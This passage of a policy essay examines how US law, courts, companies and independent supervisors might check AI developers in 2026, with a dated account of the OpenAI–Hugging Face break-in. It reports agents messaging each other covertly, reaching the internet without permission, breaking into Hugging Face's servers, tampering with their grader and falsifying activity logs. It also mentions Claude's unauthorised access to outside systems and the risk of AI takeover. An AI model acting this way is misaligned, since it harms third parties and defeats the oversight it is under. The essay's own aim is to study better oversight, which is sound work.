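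A bill by the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy had failed in the same way on 16 September, when a senator from his own party, Rand Paul, objected. The bill was named the AI Emergency Button Act, but most of the press called it the "kill switch" bill (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026) defends Paul's objection, arguing that Congress needs to understand AI better before it regulates. That argument supports holding hearings on who could press such a button and when more than it supports ignoring the question.

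The sponsors had tried to pass both bills by a shortcut that a single senator could block, so neither bill came to a vote. The Senate's leaders could still have scheduled ordinary votes, although ending a debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. The day before Paul's objection, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had three AI bills and no timetable for voting on any of them. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were also pressing the leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

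Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed going much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than humans, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A ban that covers precursors needs a threshold below superintelligence, and any threshold legislators choose may cover some existing systems.

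By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In early December, Sanders was still calling for a pause and a full ban, neither of which had become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Overriding state law

While Congress failed to pass its own rules, some of its members and the president tried to stop the states from making any. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order did not cancel SB 53, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In 2026 six senators led by Brian Schatz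 introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order. Schatz's office noted that the administration had renewed its call for Congress to override the states.

Later proposals offered something in return for limiting state law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft in the House of Representatives. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that states could still regulate how people use AI, but for three years could not regulate how companies build it. The largest developers would instead face binding federal requirements. The draft text, in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), makes the acceptable level of protection against catastrophe depend on a model's anticipated benefits. Someone would therefore have to weigh benefits such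 as faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. But Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the negotiators disagreed over how far to go, even though this was the AI safety bill most likely to pass that year.

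The two main state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's, do not so far contradict each other, though companies argue that fifty different sets of rules might, and would be expensive to follow. A company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one well-written safety framework could largely satisfy both laws. SB 53 also allows California to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. A conflict could arise if, for example, one state required developers to publish test results that another required them to keep secret.

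Giving up state laws could still be worthwhile in exchange for a federal agency that could block unsafe models. Such an agency would be a stronger check than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, neither of which lets anyone halt a release. But the states would lose their powers on the day the bill took effect, while the agency would still need staff, money and a president willing to let it act. It would be safer to keep the state laws until the agency was working, or to set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it.

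### Amodei's five principles

In the November 2026 essay that also set out his "Race to the Top", Dario Amodei gave an early outline of a federal law. Amodei proposes five elements:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to test the models and undergo audits.
3. They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without meaningful human involvement.
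5. Government and industry would pace the frontier, meaning that they would control how fast the most capable AI advances.

He adds that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them.

The first three proposals would mainly produce information. SB 53 already requires some risk assessment. The proposals on speed and pacing are more ambitious, because someone would need the authority to tell a company to wait. They are also harder to specify. A regulator enforcing a speed limit would face disputes like the one between METR and Anthropic over the company's early-warning threshold, and the developer would have billions of dollars at stake and hold most of the evidence.

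People who want AI development to stop will find the principles too weak. Sanders wants a pause, which Amodei considers infeasible and undesirable. The two sides are closer on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Casar's narrower ban and Amodei's speed limit both target it, and they differ mainly over whether to forbid it or to control how fast and how fully it happens.

Others will think the principles go too far. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported an earlier federal AI bill, but its director of policy, Patrick Hedger, objected to the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that could expose trade secrets, according to ArcaMax. Amodei's audits and embedded evaluators would raise the same concern. Legislators could address most of it by making auditors liable for leaks and limiting what they publish, as bank supervisors already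 do. Such changes would do less to satisfy Trump, who objects to any slowdown while China is competing.

Critics accused Anthropic of serving itself even before Amodei's September essay. In October 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators, and Karpf made a milder version of the charge after the essay. The charge fits the speed limit less well than the proposals on testing and evaluators, because the limit would constrain a company that uses AI heavily in its own research early on. The strength of the charge also depends heavily on whether the legal standard used Anthropic's own measurements or an agency's.

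### Suing after the harm

Courts can restrain companies even where no legislature has written a law about AI. A person injured by a product can usually sue its maker, and the prospect of paying damages gives the maker a reason to take care. This system doesn't require a regulator to predict each danger. It works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has, and after the worst catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue.

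On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI and its foundation in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing its agents to do so. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

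Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other states could adopt the same rule with little effort. Without it, a company with less control over its AI might escape liability more easily.

LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". It alleges that the company knew hundreds of rogue agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the traffic well before they understood it. If the court decides that seeing the traffic does not amount to knowing about the break-in, LASST could lose on that point. Such a ruling would give companies a reason not to look too closely at what their agents do.

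The nonprofit's other problem is standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a sufficient stake in the case. California's computer crime law lets owners of computers or data sue if they suffered a loss, but LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's computers. An advocacy group may instead be able to sue under the state's unfair competition law. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that money an organisation spends responding to an unlawful business practice can count as its own loss under that law.

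Hugging Face's users might have standing if the agents took their data, but few people would pay a lawyer to recover a small loss. A class action is meant to solve this by letting a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim. The court must first agree that the claims are similar enough, and arguing about that can take a year or more.

State law allows an attorney general to sue on the public's behalf without having suffered any loss. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The complaint has some basis, since Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. But that is a reason to investigate Anthropic too, not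 to drop the case against OpenAI.

Proving that an AI system caused harm is even harder when a person carried out the harmful act. A widow has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The two sides also disagree about whether the constitutional right to free speech protects the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A plaintiff in such a case has to show that the chatbot's answers made a difference, even though the attacker might have found the same information elsewhere.

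Even a failed lawsuit can bring out useful information, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had helped investigate the break-in, and a confidentiality agreement would generally not excuse them from testifying if a court required it. A settlement would end this process early, and companies often pay extra to keep the details secret.

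### Asking a court to stop it first

Damages come too late to prevent irreversible harm. A plaintiff can instead ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Judges can grant a temporary injunction within days or weeks, long before trial. The plaintiff generally has to show that it will probably win the case, that it would otherwise suffer harm money cannot repair, and that the order would serve the public interest.

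LASST has asked the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hacking is already illegal, but a company that breaks a court order is in contempt of court, and the judge can punish it quickly without a new trial about whether the conduct was wrong.

It is much harder to get a court order against a danger that hasn't yet materialised. A plaintiff in a federal court must show a concrete and imminent injury. Someone who fears that the next model will help terrorists make a virus shares that fear with everyone else and cannot say when an attack would happen. A judge would probably dismiss the case without considering whether the fear was justified.

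Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further than anyone else in asking a court to stop AI development. In June 2026 he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, mainly over ChatGPT's dangers to children and other users. The suit makes ten claims, including negligence, fraud and deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In the complaint he already argued for an injunction, on the grounds that OpenAI was causing "irreparable injury to the public" (Florida Phoenix, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, 2026).

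The case then moved to the federal courts and spent part of the summer there, until a federal judge sent it back to Florida's courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Disputes over which court should hear a case are routine, but frontier developers can release a new model before such a dispute is settled.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. In his motion he cited the Hugging Face break-in, an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department's website, and a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds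 that most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real harm. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

A Florida judge could grant one half of the request, an order that OpenAI keep children off ChatGPT in Florida, without much difficulty, because the lawsuit is largely about consumers and the evidence concerns what the product does to them. The other half, an order about how OpenAI trains models in other states, would need a much longer argument. Uthmeier would have to connect deceptive marketing in Florida to the danger of an unreleased model, and the judge would have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail with no statute to consult. OpenAI had also announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which could make a court order seem less urgent even though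 the company could end the pause at any time.

OpenAI was still developing new models in early December, about ten weeks after Uthmeier's request. Other states are using similar consumer laws. Texas has sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. These lawsuits may well make ChatGPT safer for teenagers, but they are a clumsy way to decide whether a company should train a more powerful model. Attorneys general are using them partly because no American law gives that decision to anyone better suited to make it.

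### Objections to legal control

AI changes faster than legislators write laws about it. For instance, SB 53 and the EU's rules rely on how much computing went into a model, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with less. California therefore has its Department of Technology review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes. Legislators can also write a general duty into law and let an agency update the details, as they have long done for medicines and aircraft.

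An agency still needs people who understand the models, and AI companies can pay them far more. It can borrow expertise from outside evaluators or from intelligence agencies, as Warner's earlier bill proposed. The federal government already reviews some models before release under a voluntary scheme, so it has some of the necessary skills. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) criticizes the government's standards for judging a model's national security risk as opaque and its responses as unpredictable. A statute could fix at least the opacity by requiring the government to publish its criteria.

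Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. An AI agency would face even more pressure to rely on the developer's tests and staff. Having several enforcers offers some protection, because a company that has won over federal officials must still deal with the attorneys general of California and New York and with the European Commission. This is a reason to be wary of a federal law that eliminates the states' role altogether.

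The objection that most persuades Trump is that American rules would help China. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) reports Warner's view that the United States can make AI safer without losing the race. Whether he is right depends on the rule. A 45-day review that began only after a company finished its own tests would take up about two-fifths of the usual gap between major models. A review that ran alongside the company's tests might add no delay. An indefinite pause would cause a much longer delay, and the case for one depends on whether China would agree to something similar.

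Rules can also prevent losses. A break-in by an American company's agents damages trust in its products abroad, and a serious accident could lead Congress to hastily pass a much harsher law. Companies that want to avoid such a law have good reason to accept a moderate one now, though each would still prefer its rivals to go first.

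## Acting before a decision becomes irreversible

About ten weeks after Florida's attorney general asked a judge to restrain OpenAI, the company was still developing new models. A delay like this does little lasting harm if somebody can undo whatever happens in the meantime. If nobody can, even a perfect ruling comes too late. Every check on a controller therefore has to satisfy a condition about time:

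*time to detect + time to decide + time to enforce < time until nobody can undo the decision*

Response time starts when the dangerous course of action begins. It includes detecting the problem and understanding what it means, getting a decision from whoever has the authority to halt the activity, and enforcing that decision until the activity has stopped.

Suppose a company starts using a flawed model in its research, and after 60 days the flaw will have spread too far to remove. If staff need 30 days to recognise the flaw, the board needs 14 to meet and vote, and engineers need 7 to disconnect the model, the company stops using it with nine days to spare. If staff need 45 days instead, the company stops six days too late, however independent the board is.

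### Which decisions nobody can undo

| Decision | What someone can still undo | Deadline for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a product feature | Almost everything, by restoring the old version | Weeks or months |
| Releasing a model on the company's own servers | Future use, but not misuse that has already happened | Before serious misuse |
| Publishing a model's weights | Nothing, once strangers have copies | The moment of publication |
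| Letting AI run AI research | Less with each generation of models | Unknown |
| Gaining a lasting military or political advantage | Little, because opponents can no longer resist | Before the advantage is secure |

A check on product features can be slow because companies can reverse changes to them, as OpenAI did when it brought back GPT-4o within days of customer complaints. A company can also switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back published weights once others have copied them, and anyone with a copy can train the safeguards away. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that weights can't be recalled the way cars can. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted the weights online, and Meta had no way to get the copies back.

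AI-run research is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible because it may have no obvious point of no return. In principle the company can go back to an older model and have people redo the work, but there is a deadline for doing so and nobody knows when it is. Going back gets harder as each generation of AI builds the next, because a hidden flaw can pass to the successors while the staff who might have found it leave or get out of practice.

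A lasting military or political advantage is the worst case because it disables the checks on whoever holds it. After an AI-enabled coup of the kind Forethought describes, a court could still rule against the new leaders, but nobody would enforce the ruling.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads.

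A panel of 40 independent experts, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, described the same difficulty with AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned in July that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

Amodei gave a similar reason for waiting until September 2026 to call for slower progress. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

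He may be right about both dates, but a developer can always argue that the next model will be more instructive than the current one. By the time Amodei changed his mind, AI was already speeding up its own development and his company had committed enormous sums to computing power, so slowing down had become much harder.

To keep technology under control, Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct, so that mistakes do little harm and people discover them quickly. An AI developer could do this by offering a model on its own servers for a year before it considers publishing the weights, or by keeping enough human researchers to carry on without its newest AI. Either step would give any check on the developer more time to work.

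### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident by date

The 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face are a rare case in which outsiders can date each part of the timing condition. OpenAI was training and testing several models, including a research model it never intended to release. In many of these runs, it meant the AI agents to work separately and without internet access. The 27 June date comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the other dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

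| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI completes its repairs; agents regain internet access and resume their messages |
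| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI begins stopping the evaluations and connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI began to stop the agents 68 days after the first message, eight days after they had broken into Hugging Face. Most of the delay was in detecting the problem. A team saw some of the signs in May, about two weeks after the first message, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI began stopping evaluations on 19 July, the same day it recognised the problem, so a faster off switch would have made little difference. A rule requiring the team to report what it saw in May to someone responsible for security might have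 prevented the break-in.

The staff on call on 27 June had an alert and the power to stop the evaluation. Stopping it within the next two weeks would have helped, but they did not understand how serious the activity was. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The July repairs also show that a pause can achieve very little. OpenAI removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the affected system and restarted its evaluations without working out why the agents were communicating. The agents were exchanging messages again by the day the rebuild finished, and they broke into Hugging Face three days later.

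OpenAI needed still more time to understand the cause. It first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and only later understood that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. When OpenAI searched old training records with better monitors, it found that unauthorised communication had become more common over one training run. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. The monitors benefited from hindsight, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could have found the same pattern in May.

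Most of the damage was reversible. The companies could replace stolen passwords and rebuild their servers, but nobody could undo the exposure of the private code the agents had copied. More capable agents might have done much more damage in the same eight days.

### The response from outside

Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own servers and told the public three days before OpenAI's alert on 19 July. Governments took longer. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, about five weeks after it disclosed its role, and other states asked the company to preserve documents.

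Mandatory reporting did not help much. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Californian officials thought the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but Constantin (2026) warns in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

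The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The panel concluded that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it reviewed options for governments without recommending any.

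Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected companies' liability. The dates partly support them, since OpenAI needed no new science to act on the warnings in May and June. But the panel did address ordinary negligence. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), calls overlooked basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. The panel treats agents that adopt their own goals and hide their actions as the graver concern, and repairing only a company's network would not fix models that had learned to cheat.

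No regulator or court could have stopped this break-in, because none knew about it. They might still prevent a worse one. If Amodei is right that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months of his September essay, they have until sometime between March and September 2027 to act.

### Four models in seven weeks

Senator Warner's bill would have given the government access to a model 45 days before its release. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

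A 45-day review could keep up with this pace only if the reviewers could examine several models at once. A regulator with one expert team would fall further behind with every release. Suppose Google submitted the four models about 16 days apart and the team spent the full 45 days on each. The team would start on the fourth model on day 135, but Google could have released it on day 94, because the bill counted days from when the government received access, not from when the review began. More teams would solve this, and reviewers could reuse some work if the models were closely related.

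A review before release would also have missed the model that OpenAI mainly blames for the break-in. In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release, so the 45 days would never have begun.

### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

A review of fixed length also becomes less useful as progress speeds up. The best evidence of a speedup is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were now improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. At that rate, models change as much during a 45-day review as they used to in 90 days.

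The estimate covers one company and only tasks with a clear definition of success. A model could get much better at those tasks without improving as fast at deciding which experiments are worth running. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

Five days later Anthropic announced in its amended prospectus that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build rather than on observations of current ones. A threshold that a forecast can trigger is a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma because nobody has to wait for proof, though Anthropic still decides what to forecast.

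### Models that never leave the company

Most AI rules assume that a company develops a product, releases it and then answers for it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how this assumption affects the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a 2025 federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. It identifies three gaps in how these rules treat models that companies use internally.

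It is unclear how far the rules cover models used only inside a company. California and New York expect a large developer to review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". The word could mean hours of use, the number of staff or how much the company relies on the results. The federal bill defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without complying could not apply to a model that never leaves that custody. The EU's act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper think this would include most internal models once they are connected to tools, but that reading has not been tested.

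The rules also rely on checks at fixed times, while internal models can change every day. In California and New York, developers send the state a confidential summary of their internal risks every quarter and decide for themselves which changes are large enough to need a new disclosure. A model assessed in January could receive extra training and new tools throughout February and be very different by March, even if no single change seemed important. OpenAI's agents went from their first message to the break-in in about two months, which is less than the time between quarterly summaries.

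Regulators still lack information about models that companies use only internally. Customers, researchers and journalists quickly notice the faults of a public model, but an internal one may leave no trace outside the company. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. New York makes large developers register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. California and New York also accept summaries without requiring the underlying test results.

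Kwon and Casper suggest that legal duties could depend on what a system does, for example whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure or works without the usual safeguards. A company could not escape such duties by calling the work research, but regulators would rely on the company to describe the system honestly. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify but would sometimes restrict harmless uses and allow dangerous ones. Kwon and Casper also warn that broad rules could burden legitimate research and expose trade secrets.

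GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to near misses in May, OpenAI would have had to report what its team saw by about mid-June, roughly a month before the break-in. The state might not have understood the report either, but writing it would have forced someone senior at OpenAI to ask what the messages were.

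### The argument against secret development

Companies can also keep capable models secret. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically heard of a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to try to lengthen this gap while using the system to build more powerful ones, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government order to stop. If he is right, outsiders will lose months of the available time before they know there is anything to check.

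Kokotajlo once thought that openness would make the danger worse by starting a race that the least careful developer would win. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, that the Chinese government will find out through spying, and that secrecy mainly keeps information from the people who might restrain an AI project. The Manhattan Project, for example, hid the atomic bomb from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

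Kokotajlo proposes that companies report their best internal test results once they reach a certain level of capability, and publish a detailed argument for why their work is safe. Employees could criticise that argument publicly without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use. He does not want companies to publish their weights, which terrorists could use. Kokotajlo thinks his proposal could multiply the brainpower devoted to finding problems by 10 to 1,000. He admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and that the same few people would still make the decisions.

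Anthropic made the opposite assumption when it redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping rivals. Both views can be right about different kinds of information. Rivals can learn from a test score that something is possible, and from a training method how to do it. Kokotajlo mostly wants companies to publish information like test scores. His historical argument is weaker because it rests on one project. Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb from scientists who worked on it, so the case also supports better security.

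### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Outsiders who know about a problem can still lose weeks arguing over whether it is serious enough to stop for. A company can shorten the argument by settling in advance what will make it stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish two durations for every new generation of models: the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review that it defined before starting.

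These times don't measure safety, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. But they can reveal what Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt, the important questions about one generation that are still unanswered when the company starts on the next. Suppose a new generation appears every 60 days and raises ten such questions, and reviewers settle eight. After five generations, ten questions remain open. If a new generation appears every 30 days, the same reviewers settle only four questions each time, and 30 remain open after five generations, in half the time.

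A developer can limit this debt by publishing conditions it must meet before taking the next step. Before it trains a successor, for example, it might have to finish certain tests on its current model, investigate every serious incident, and either resolve or openly accept each known uncertainty. Medical researchers similarly register what will count as success before a trial begins, so that they can't change the criteria afterwards.

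Automatic pauses deal with emergencies without requiring anyone to argue for stopping during a panic. American stock exchanges, for example, stop all trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7% in a day. An AI company could stop an evaluation whenever an agent reached the internet without permission. Such a rule would have stopped OpenAI's evaluations in late May. It would also have needed a condition for restarting, such as a written explanation of the cause from someone outside the team, because the company interrupted its evaluations in July but resumed them too early.

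Companies can ignore their own rules, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting an independent supervisor halt actions on a short, published list. These would include starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would first raise a concern with a named executive, then the board and then an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. In an emergency, the supervisor could order a short stop that only the independent body could extend, and the company would have the right to a fast appeal.

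Bank supervisors get such powers from the law, but AI companies could begin with a contract. A company can publish its two times on its own without falling behind. It would be at a disadvantage if only its training runs could be stopped, so Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the power to stop runs take effect only once enough developers have signed. They want a law eventually, because a company could still withdraw from the contract or move its work abroad when stopping became expensive.

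### Gaming the rules

A company could record training as starting later than it did, define the review so narrowly that it leaves out the most worrying questions, or split a large change into many small updates, each below the threshold. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to try such tactics as soon as the numbers matter. They propose that the supervisor keep the original logs and publish any change in how the company counts. These precautions help, but someone still has to use judgement when defining and measuring the trigger.

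A stopping rule can speed up the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced automatic halts for its stock markets and abandoned them within a week. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices towards the level that triggered a halt. An AI company that expected a halt on training runs above a certain size might likewise hurry to start one before the rule took effect. Applying the rule to runs already in progress would remove most of the incentive to rush.

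The models can cheat as well. OpenAI's agents tampered with the system that graded them and falsified records of their activity, so any log that triggers a pause has to be stored where the agents can't change it.

### False alarms

In autumn 2026, AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If each one had stopped all research, staff would soon have learned to ignore or disable the alarm.

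The right threshold for a pause depends on what the pause costs. Suppose stopping one evaluation for three days costs $2 million and would prevent a break-in that would do $1 billion of damage. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real break-in is above 0.2%, so nearly 500 false alarms for each real break-in would be acceptable. If halting a major training run for six months costs $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage, the chance has to be above 10%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company should order short, cheap pauses quickly and require better evidence for long ones. The threshold should be lower for irreversible harms such as mass death, because money understates the loss.

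Staff should therefore be free to stop a single evaluation without asking anyone, as Toyota workers can stop a production line. The supervisor can use the short pause to find out whether a longer one is justified.

### The cost of waiting

Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people will die because a pause postponed a cure.

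Suppose AI will eventually save ten million lives a year and a 45-day pause delays all of that by 45 days. The delay would lead to about 1.2 million deaths. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the pause would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.015 percentage points, or one in 6,500. Counting future generations as well would strengthen the case for pausing.

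The actual harm from a pause is probably smaller, because medical researchers could keep using existing models while developers paused work on new ones. But if reviewers learned nothing during the pause, or less careful rivals took the lead, patients would have waited for no benefit. A pause is much easier to justify when the people who order it can name the question they need time to answer.

The other irreversible risk is that an authoritarian government gains a lasting military advantage while democracies wait. A country six months ahead could pause for 45 days and keep most of its lead, but four such pauses in a row would use it up unless its rival paused too. Short pauses that end unless the supervisor publishes reasons to extend them would limit the lost time. They would also need a condition for resuming work, or a company could wait for the deadline and continue without fixing the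 problem.

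## Who restrains governments and other overseers

A supervisor with the power to halt a company's training run could misuse that power, for example by stopping only companies that have annoyed a minister, or could be too timid to use it. Somebody therefore has to watch the supervisor, and somebody else has to watch that person. Philosophers call this problem a regress. Adding another layer never solves it, because whoever is at the top still answers to nobody.

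Governments are the strongest external check on AI companies, but they also buy the companies' models. An official authorized to halt a model may want to use it for spying or war. A head of state could also use AI to seize power, so giving governments more authority could shift unchecked control of AI from a chief executive to a leader who commands an army.

### Three answers to the regress

James Madison wanted to divide power among branches of government that would restrain one another, with none above the rest. In Federalist 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, he argued that each branch should have the means and the motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. He also wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the others for their appointments and pay.

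Branches of government restrain each other only if the people in them want different things. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes point out in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American politicians compete mainly as members of parties, so a Congress led by the president's party has little reason to resist the president.

A branch also needs to know what the others are doing and be able to use what it knows. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "not wittingly". Wyden knew about the agency's bulk collection of phone records, but secrecy rules prevented him from correcting Clapper in public. Voters found out three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents to reporters.

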